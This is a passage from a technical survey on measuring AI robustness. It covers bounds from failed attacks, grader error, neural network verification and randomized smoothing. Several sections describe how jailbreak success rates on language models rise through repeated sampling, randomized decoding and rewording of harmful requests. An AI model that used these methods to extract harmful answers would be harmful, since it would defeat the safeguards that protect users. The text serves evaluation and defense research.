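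and if the rate is higher, the expected score falls. By an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939, such a score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore look at the score after every attempt and claim a rate below 1% as soon as it gets there. This takes 332 attempts with no success or 587 with one, compared with 299 and 473 when the number is fixed in advance. Keeping a similar score for every possible rate, and discarding each rate whose score reaches 20, gives an upper bound that the tester can read off at any time.

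Publishing only the best result from several versions of a classifier can also be misleading. If a developer tests 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and runs 299 attempts on each, there is a 64% chance that at least one version will have no failures. To correct for this, the developer can test the chosen version again with 299 new attempts, or divide the 5% risk of error among the 20 tests, which raises the number of attempts needed per version to 597.

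Graders make mistakes too. When the output is a class label, anyone can see whether an attack worked, but deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful usually falls to another model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation between the true rate p and the share of attempts that the grader marks as successes:

expected share marked = t · p + f · (1 − p)

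where t is the share of real successes that the grader recognizes and f is the share of failures that it wrongly marks. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each. But it makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite a real case in which graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models.

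The upper bound on p depends on t, because p can't be more than the upper bound on the marked share divided by t. Suppose a grader marks 45 out of 50 known successes. The Clopper–Pearson method then gives 80% as a lower bound on t. If the grader marks none of 299 attempts, the bound on p is 1% ÷ 0.8 = 1.25%. The confidence falls to 90%, because each of the two bounds may be wrong 5% of the time. The 50 known successes must also resemble the ones that would occur in the test. False alarms are a smaller problem than missed successes, because a person can check the few answers that the grader marks, while missed successes are scattered among answers that nobody reads.

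Finally, p applies only to the version that the tester attacked. Retraining the classifier, changing its threshold or rewriting its instructions can change p, and the old count can't reliably bound the new value. Running the old attempts again is not enough if the developer used them to make the update, because a filter that had only memorized all 299 would pass the test.

### The attempts that nobody sampled

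Even if a tester avoids all these mistakes, the bound applies only to the distribution the attempts were drawn from. For the linear classifier from the first section, 299 random changes without a success would correctly give a bound of 1%, and 299 million would give a far lower one. Yet an attacker who knows the weights succeeds on every image.

The same thing happens when the sampled attempts come from a real attack. If the 40 requests in *Claudini* are a random sample of harmful requests, the best published attack's 19 successes give an upper bound of about 62% on its success rate. The best new attack reached 80%. The 62% bound still holds for the published attack, but attackers can now use the new one.

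Sometimes rewording a request is enough to raise the success rate far above a bound calculated from the original wording. Angell and colleagues had another language model rephrase 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, about the spread of xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most successful rewording. A tester who asked the original question 10,000 times would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer and could have reported an upper bound of 0.03%.

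The tester can close this gap only when she controls the distribution she samples from. A defender does this when she adds random noise to copies of an input and certifies the classifier's majority vote over them. Counts from spoof tests on fingerprint sensors or from red-team contests apply only to the fake fingerprints used or the people who took part.

### When two success rates can be compared

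According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a difference between two attack success rates means that one system is safer or one attack is better if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, which would be unfair at any sample size. The second, measurement validity, is that the counts measure those probabilities.

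The tester makes the probabilities explicit by defining a threat model with three parts: a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. She must also say how she combines several attempts at one request into a single result.

One published comparison failed on this last point. It reported that Generation Exploitation got harmful answers to 89% of requests from a Llama 2 model, while GCG, a gradient-based attack, got them for 31%. GCG had one answer per request, while Generation Exploitation drew eight answers under each of 49 settings for the model's random choice of words, and a scoring model picked the best of the 392. If a request has a 1% chance of a harmful answer on each attempt, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 attempts is 98%.

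Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much the settings contributed. They put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models, 49 times under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% for nearly all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily as word choice became more random. More randomness lowered the success probability of many requests but raised others from practically zero to a few percent, which is often enough for at least one success in 49 tries. As with the two systems that both averaged 1%, similar average success rates led to different results over repeated attempts, here within a single model.

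Simple repetition can therefore compete with elaborate attacks. A large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods gave each about 50 tries per request and reported a success rate of 88% for the best one on Llama 2 7B. As a baseline, it submitted each plain request once. When Chouldechova and colleagues submitted each plain request 50 times at a very random sampling setting, 83% of the requests got at least one answer that counted as a success. They used a different grader, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the 17 methods had scored below 60% on Llama 2 7B.

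Another problem with that comparison is that many of its 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, clearly not violate it for two, and be borderline for seven. Counting answers to harmless requests as successful attacks inflates a model's attack success rate.

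### Estimating failures too rare to count

Plain sampling needs more attempts as failures get rarer. Ruling out a failure probability of one in a billion at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion attempts. Two older statistical methods can estimate such probabilities with far fewer attempts, but they still measure a failure rate over a fixed distribution.

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, Q, in which failures are common, and corrects for the change. If P(x) is the probability of output x under the real model and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

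p ≈ average of h(x) · P(x)/Q(x) over samples from Q

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and an altered copy gives one in every two. If the copy is 5,000 times as likely as the original to produce each harmful answer, each one counts as 1/5,000. In 500 samples from the copy, about 250 harmful answers add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 0.0001. With 500 samples from the original, we would probably have found no harmful answers. But if the original gives some kind of harmful answer that the copy hardly ever gives, that kind will usually be missing from the sample, and the estimate will be too low with no sign of the error.

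Angell and colleagues made their altered copies by adding a vector to the model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse. They mixed these copies with the original model so that every answer the original could give remained possible. With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. The comparison left out every request for which the plain samples contained no harmful answer, so it tested the method only down to probabilities of about one in 10,000. The paper also lists estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which are too low to check with 10,000 plain samples.

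Multilevel splitting approaches a rare failure in stages. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied it to neural networks, with a score that reaches zero when the network makes a mistake. For adversarial examples, the score is the negative of the margin. Their version works like this:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs from the permitted region.
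2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores, and make the lowest score among them the new level.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero.

The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each round. For example, if 10% survive each of the first six rounds and 40% survive the last, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million. Without the random steps in the fourth stage, the sample would soon consist of copies of a few inputs.

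Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small collision-detection network with 500 properties that other researchers had already settled by proof. The network violated 172 of them on at least one permitted input each and never violated the other 328. Splitting found a violation for all 172, typically in about 3 seconds each. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs took about 3 minutes per property and missed eight of the 172. For each of those eight, the zero-success rule would have given a bound of 3 in 10 billion. That bound was probably correct, but it would not have ruled out an attack, because an attacker needs only one violating input.

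On larger image networks, the estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work. But the method must stop at some cutoff probability, because the level never reaches zero if there are no failures. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set the cutoff at e⁻²⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The linear classifier's failure rate under random changes is below 10⁻¹⁷⁹, so the method would have recorded no failures even with this cutoff. They warn that their approach may be unsuitable when there is an effective adversary, since the adversarial examples may occupy a region whose probability is below the cutoff, or even zero.

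Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted splitting to text. Their method pauses while the model is writing, sorts the unfinished answers into groups, and continues more of them from groups that look likely to end badly. Each answer carries a weight, so that the extra copies don't inflate the estimate. They compared the method with Angell and colleagues' importance sampling and with Twisted SMC, which trains a guide for the model's word choices. Each had 1,024 samples per run on Llama-3.1-8B, and the figures are averages over five runs:

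| Kind of harmful answer | Plain sampling (10,000 answers) | Twisted SMC | Importance sampling | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

The weighted ensemble came closest each time, but all three methods gave estimates that were too low in the first two rows. At these rates, the methods may not be worth the trouble, because plain sampling with 1,024 answers would estimate the 2.59% rate with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, about the same as the spread between runs of the weighted ensemble.

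The methods are more useful for rarer events. In another test, a small model wrote a toxic continuation to a children's story about 12 times in a million. With 14,336 samples, plain sampling would find no cases in 84% of runs. Over 40 runs, estimates from the best versions of the weighted ensemble averaged within 5% of the reference value. However, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the estimate, so a single run could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The reference value was also uncertain, because it was based on about 13 cases in a million samples. Its 95% interval was about 7 to 21 in a million.

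In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied even rarer events in very small models, for which reference values were available from 4.3 billion random inputs. They estimated how often a given word would be the model's top choice when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling over input texts often returned zero for the rarest words because it never found an input that produced them. A method that recombines parts of the model's internal activations avoided zeros but generally overestimated, most of all for the rarest words. Splitting in the space of activations gave estimates centered closest to the true values, but its errors varied more from word to word. The ranking of the last two methods depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates. Someone who needs an upper bound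 would prefer the method that tends to overestimate, although it could still underestimate the probability of a particular word.

### Extrapolating from the tail

Another way to deal with scale is to extrapolate from how the worst cases grow. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first estimate each test request's probability p of producing the unwanted behavior. They then fit a line, on a suitable scale, relating the ten highest probabilities to how rare such requests are. The line implies that −log p for the worst of n requests shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The forecast is then 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the worst of 10,000 and about 10⁻³·⁴, or 0.04%, for the worst of 100,000.

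Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling whole answers. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all test sizes, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests on the same scale, were too low in 72%.

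In a smaller experiment with whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were right three times out of four about when some request would have more than a 50% chance of working. Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and found that the forecasts matched the other 70% well.

In both studies, the test requests and the later requests came from the same source. Jones and colleagues state this as an assumption and note that real adversaries may adjust their requests to the model. A trend measured on unoptimized requests cannot be used to forecast results for optimized ones.

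## Proofs about a fixed network

A proof can cover every allowed change to an input, including changes that attacks and random sampling would never find. Verification software takes a fixed network, one input and a perturbation budget, and tries to find a lower bound on the margin that holds throughout the permitted region. If that bound is above zero, no attack within the budget can change the network's answer on that input.

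### Intervals on a small network

Consider a network with two inputs and the output

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in these networks, replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive number unchanged. The classifier labels an input "positive" if the output is above 0.7. The input (0.5, 0.5) gives an output of 1, and the attacker may change each of the two numbers by up to 0.1.

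Interval bound propagation (IBP) works out the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take, one step at a time:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Output | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The lower bound of 0.6 is below the threshold, so it proves neither that the classifier is robust nor that it can fail. An output of 0.6 would require x₁ to be 0.4 in the first term and 0.6 in the second. IBP bounds each term separately, without requiring x₁ to have the same value in both.

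The same method works for a layer of any size. If the values entering a layer have centers c and half-widths r, and the layer has weights W and constants b, the values leaving it have centers Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. We then apply ReLU to both ends of each interval. The whole calculation takes little more computation than running the network twice, but the slack grows from layer to layer.

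### Straight lines and case splits

CROWN, a method from 2018, bounds each ReLU with straight lines instead of constants, which preserves some of the connection between the terms. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) ÷ (u − l)

For z = x₁ − x₂, between −0.2 and 0.2, the line is 0.5z + 0.1. The other ReLU never receives a negative number here, so it is simply x₁ + x₂. The output is therefore at least

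x₁ + x₂ − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1

which is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = 0.4, where it equals exactly 0.7. The classifier needs more than 0.7, so CROWN narrowly fails. Where a calculation needs a line below the ReLU, any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 will do, and a later version called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the best final bound.

Splitting the problem into cases finishes the proof. If x₁ − x₂ is negative or zero, the second ReLU is zero and the output is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.8. If x₁ − x₂ is positive, the output is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is also at least 0.8. The output is therefore never below 0.8, and the classifier always predicts "positive". The proof needs the algebra as well as the split, because plain intervals would still give a lower bound of only 0.6 in the second case.

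Branch and bound repeats this on larger networks. The software computes a bound, and if that bound isn't good enough, it picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign, splits on the sign, and computes a bound for each half. It stops splitting a branch once its bound is good enough. In the worst case, 30 undecided ReLUs lead to more than a billion branches, so good bounds and a good choice of where to split are essential. When a network has only a few inputs, splitting the input region often works better.

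### Exact encodings and their cost

A verifier can also hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming adds a variable a for each undecided ReLU, which must be either 0 or 1. For y = ReLU(z) in the example, the conditions are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 0.2a, y ≤ z + 0.2(1 − a)

These conditions force y to equal z when a = 1 and zero when a = 0. The solver finds that the smallest value of x₁ + x₂ − y is 0.8. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, adding the last two conditions would give y ≤ 0.5z + 0.1, which is CROWN's line, and the minimum would again be 0.7.

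To prove that every permitted input has an output above 0.7, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for one with an output of 0.7 or less. It chooses which ReLUs to treat as switched on, uses linear arithmetic to check whether that choice is possible, and records the combinations that led to a contradiction so that it never tries them again.

Given unlimited time, a complete verifier returns either a proof or a counterexample. Mixed-integer programming, SMT and branch and bound are complete for ReLU networks. IBP and CROWN on their own are incomplete, so they may return "unknown" however long they run. In practice, complete verifiers also return "unknown" when they reach a time limit, and certified accuracy counts those images as not certified.

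Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete; *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) cites proofs from 2017 and 2021. The problem is NP-hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let every input lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" fails only when x₂ is 1 and the other two are 0. ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) is 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so it penalizes any input that is neither true nor false. A network that sums these terms over all conditions and variables can output zero only if some assignment satisfies every condition. Proving that the output is always positive therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution. The problem is also in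 NP, because anyone who knows which ReLUs are on in a counterexample can find one quickly by linear programming.

Unless P equals NP, no verifier can be fast on every network, but many networks can still be verified in practice. The yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, includes 100 networks that encode random puzzles with up to 100 variables, and in 2026 four verifiers solved all of them.

### How far verifiers reach

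VNN-COMP began in 2020, and *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) records that the networks and the properties to prove grew larger and more complex every year. Each case consists of a network, a permitted region, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won the latest round. The tool combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (93.8%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

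The overall share hides large differences between kinds of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per case | Cases | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 61.5% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 80.0% |
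| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 100% |

Verifiers have improved greatly on the collision-avoidance networks. In the first attempts, single cases took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The transformers are tiny and the budget is only 1/255, yet verifiers left more than a third of the cases unresolved. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its cases allow only a single pixel to change, so the 100% doesn't mean that verifiers can handle networks of this size at the usual budgets.

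None of these shares is a certified accuracy. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets leave out the images that plain CROWN could already prove robust, to make the test harder. Across the competition, a deliberately simple entry that ran PGD and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting, solved 46% of the cases.

### Networks built for verification

An adversarially trained network usually has so many undecided ReLUs that branch and bound runs out of time. Certified training avoids this by producing a network that is easier to verify. For each training image, the program computes interval bounds on the margins and trains the network on the loss at the worst margins those bounds allow. This loss is at least as large as the true worst-case loss, so reducing it strengthens the guarantee for that image.

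The price is a restriction on what the network can compute. The function 2 · ReLU(x₂) also has a minimum of 0.8 on the region in the example, and intervals find that minimum exactly. Training on interval bounds favors functions of this kind, even where another function would classify more images correctly. Newer methods soften the restriction. SABR propagates intervals from a smaller box around an adversarial example that PGD has found, and MTL-IBP minimizes a weighted sum:

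w · (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − w) · (loss on PGD examples)

Neither the sum nor the small box gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss during training, but this does no harm because a complete verifier checks the finished network separately. Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds than IBP gives worse results. Melis and colleagues explain this by citing earlier work, which showed that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and hard to minimize.

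Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, replaces the second loss with one that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" of the same design. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, the teacher had 88.67% clean accuracy and the certifiable network had 79.21%. With a budget of 8/255, the teacher had 73.55% and the certifiable network had 53.69%. Ordinary training reaches about 95% clean accuracy.

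The choice of w moves a network along this trade-off, so a comparison at one setting can mislead. Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods across the whole range and found that poor tuning had weakened earlier results for the older ones. CROWN-IBP, from 2020, gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy at 2/255 over the best published result. At 8/255 all four methods performed about equally well, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at that budget has stalled. In Melis and colleagues' comparison, plain IBP certifies 35.28% of images at 8/255 and AD-CERT certifies 35.84%.

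Lipschitz networks are designed to limit how much a change to the input can change the output. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the size of the change to its input. If every class score has this property, a change of size ε can reduce the margin by at most 2Lε, so any image with a larger margin keeps its classification. Once L is known, this certificate requires only a single run of the network, as Brau and colleagues point out.

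It is hard to find a good L for an existing network. The simplest method is to multiply the constants of the layers. In the small network, changing both inputs by 0.1 changes each hidden value by at most 0.2, and the difference between two hidden values by at most 0.4. This gives L = 4 and a lower bound of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is no better than the bound from intervals. The true constant is 2, which gives 0.8. With 20 layers that each have a constant of 2, the product is about a million, and the certificate is too weak to be useful. Designers of Lipschitz networks therefore restrict every layer to a constant of 1.

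SortNet, a network of this type for L∞ changes, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, higher than any ReLU network in Melis and colleagues' comparison. Its clean accuracy is 54.84%. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is 56.94%, compared with 65.08% for AD-CERT, and its clean accuracy is 11 points lower than AD-CERT's. The method also limits the choice of architecture, because standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no global Lipschitz constant.

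### Certified and robust accuracy side by side

The highest deterministic certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 in these studies are 66.04% at 2/255, for a seven-layer convolutional network trained with MTL-IBP, and SortNet's 40.39% at 8/255. The table sets them beside robust accuracy under AutoAttack, where Melis and colleagues or RobustBench measured it:

| ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
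|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Seven layers, adversarial training | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Seven layers, AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 2/255 | Seven layers, MTL-IBP | 83.54% | – | 66.04% |
| 8/255 | Seven layers, adversarial training | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Seven layers, AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |
| 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, top of RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |

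Loose bounds explain very little of the AD-CERT networks' certified error. At 8/255, attacks and proofs together leave fewer than 1% of the images undecided, so the network fails on about 63% of them and a better verifier could improve the certified result by less than one percentage point. At 2/255, 3.3% of the images are undecided.

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, ran out of time on 6.58% of the images for the MTL-IBP network. The network's worst-case error rate at 2/255 is therefore between 27.4% and 34.0%. A wider version of the same network has a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%, but 14.33% of its images are undecided. If most of those are safe, the wider network is more robust, and its certified accuracy is lower only because the proofs are harder.

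When a network has only had adversarial training, its robustness remains mostly undecided. The "about 0%" comes from ten images, none of which the verifier could prove robust within 1,000 seconds. If those images are treated as a random sample, the provable share could still be as high as 26%. The true worst-case accuracy of the 2/255 network could be anywhere from almost nothing to 72.41%. Later attacks have seldom lowered the AutoAttack results of adversarially trained networks by much, which makes the upper end seem far more likely but does not prove it.

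The best robust accuracy at 8/255 is 33 points higher than the best certified accuracy. At least 19 of those points can't be due to loose bounds, because SortNet misclassifies 45% of the images even without an attack, and no verifier could certify those as correct. The rest may come from a mixture of loose bounds and further weakness in the network. Part of the difference also arises because the RobustBench leader is larger and was trained on much more data.

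### When "proved" is too strong

The mathematics above assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. CROWN's lower bound for the small network was exactly 0.7, which doesn't prove the property because the output must exceed 0.7. In 64-bit arithmetic, however, 0.5 × 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 comes out as 0.7000000000000001, so a program that compares this with 0.7 will report the property as proved. The property does hold here, since the real minimum is 0.8, but for a network whose output really was 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1, the same program would certify an input that has a counterexample at (0.4, 0.4). A careful verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say that their tool, which came third in 2026, is sound in this sense on ordinary processors, but much of the fastest verification runs on graphics processors.

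The network also rounds numbers when it runs, and the result can depend on the order in which a processor adds them. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that were outside the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another claimed to refute it with an input just outside the region, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the region and work on a fixed reference version of the software. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the results in very close cases may still depend on how a network is run.

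Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as wrong. One new tool gave 955 wrong answers, but most seem to come from a bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples, which is much less serious than a false proof. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave one. Eight of NeuralSAT's errors and the one from α,β-CROWN were on SoundnessBench, a set of 60 cases in which the designers had hidden counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding.

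Such tests are necessary because a false proof is hard to notice. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition accepts a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the small transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The designers of that set had removed nearly every image for which PGD could find an adversarial example, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would probably have scored just as well. ACT may still have a better method for transformers, but it also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

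Some answers that the competition counted as verified were not proofs. SobolBox samples the region, searches around the most promising points and, if it finds no violation, may report that the property holds. The competition credited it with 204 such answers, which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound".

The word "certified" is sometimes used just as loosely outside competitions. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far an attack can push a medical image classifier's stated confidence away from its real accuracy. The bound requires a Lipschitz constant for the confidence, which the paper estimates from the size of the gradient at the original image, so a network with masked gradients would appear almost perfectly stable. The paper calls this estimate a first-order approximation. In tests with vision transformers, the "certified" bound held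 for 90% to 99% of the groups of predictions checked. On data that differed from the calibration images, it held much less often, in some settings for fewer than half of the groups.

### From tested images to new ones

A proof applies to one input, one network and one budget. The small network's lowest output is 1 − 2ε, so the proof holds for any ε below 0.15 and fails at 0.15. An image certified at 8/255 may have an adversarial example at 9/255, or after a rotation of one degree.

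Verifiers can handle some changes that norms describe badly, but the region must still be defined numerically. One set of VNN-COMP cases covers the images that a camera would record if it moved by a hundredth of a millimeter or turned very slightly, and α,β-CROWN verified 93 of those 100 cases. Another set covers sentences put to a chatbot. Its designers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted them to lists of 30 numbers, and used the smallest box containing them all as the region. The best tools verified 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A proof covers every point in the box, but an attacker may find a rewording that falls outside it, and some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence.

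The certified share can be extended to images outside the test set only if the test images are a random sample of the images the network will meet. The MTL-IBP network has 6,604 certified images out of 10,000. Under that assumption, the binomial method gives 95% confidence that at least 65.3% of new images would be certifiable, and that the worst-case error rate is therefore at most 34.7%. With 66 certified images out of 100, the bound on the error rate would be 43%. Unlike a bound calculated from failed attacks, this one covers attacks that nobody has thought of, provided they stay within 2/255. The bound doesn't identify which new images are safe, but the verifier can check whether the network's answer on each one is stable.

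The calculation also requires that the developers chose the network without looking at the test images. Kaulen and colleagues describe tuning on the test set as widespread in certified training and "clearly problematic", although they did it themselves so that their results would be comparable. When they tuned on held-out training images instead, every method did worse on the test set, though some of that drop may come from having fewer images to train on. The network with 66.04% certified accuracy comes from the same training library and was probably tuned the same way, so the 34.7% is likely to be somewhat too low. Certifying the finished network on new images would correct this, but it would take more computing time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying Kaulen and colleagues' MTL-IBP networks for 2/255 took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and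 left the ranking of the best networks unchanged.

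## Certificates from voting over random noise

Verification software has to analyze every layer of a network, so it works best on small networks and on networks trained to be verified. Randomized smoothing avoids this analysis by changing the classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary network on all of them, and returns the class with the most votes. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't shift the vote much. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives the exact maximum shift, using no information about the network except how it votes.

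### The radius and why it holds

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for every pixel value. Let p_A be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, A, and p_B the probability for the runner-up, B. The smoothed classifier then returns A for every changed image whose L2 distance from the original is less than

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

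Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the area under the standard normal curve to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, so the radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The formula is easiest to understand for a network with a flat decision boundary, which gives each class a half-space. If 90% of the noisy copies land on A's side, the boundary is 1.28σ from the image. An attacker who moves the image a distance d straight towards the boundary reduces A's share to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), which reaches 50% when d is 1.28σ. For this network, the radius is exactly the distance to the boundary.

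No other network with the same 90% can do worse. To see why, fix a change δ and try to design the network most vulnerable to it. The design must label 90% of the noise around the original image A, but it should label as little as possible of the noise around the changed image A. Any noisy image z has a probability density under both kinds of noise, and the ratio of the second density to the first is

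exp(δ·z/σ² + a constant)

This ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ and is constant at right angles to it. The most efficient way to fill the 90% quota is to start with the points where the ratio is lowest, and those points all lie on one side of a plane perpendicular to δ. The most vulnerable network therefore labels a half-space as A. Neyman and Pearson proved the general form of this argument in 1933 to find the best test of which of two distributions a sample came from. When there are more than two classes, the worst network also labels a half-space on the far side as B, and the vote is tied when the length of δ equals R, the average of the two planes' distances from the image.

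The vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius, because the half-space network has the same shares and fails just beyond R. A given network may still be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. Cohen and colleagues used a version of PGD to attack a smoothed ImageNet classifier on images it had certified. They found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of these images and within twice the radius for 53%.

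### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A, with a 0.1% risk of error.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

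When all 100,000 votes agree, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ. Dissenting votes reduce it:

| Votes against the candidate | Lower bound on p_A | Radius | Radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.99976 | 3.49σ | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.989 | 2.29σ | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.897 | 1.26σ | 0.6 |
| 40,000 | 0.595 | 0.24σ | 0.1 |
| 49,600 | 0.499 | abstains | – |

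The largest radius that can be certified grows very slowly with the number of votes. If the vote is unanimous, 1,000 votes certify a radius of 2.46σ, while 4σ takes about 218,000 votes and 5σ about 24 million.

The certificate covers every attack within the radius because the defender chooses the noise distribution and draws fresh noise after the attacker has settled on an image.

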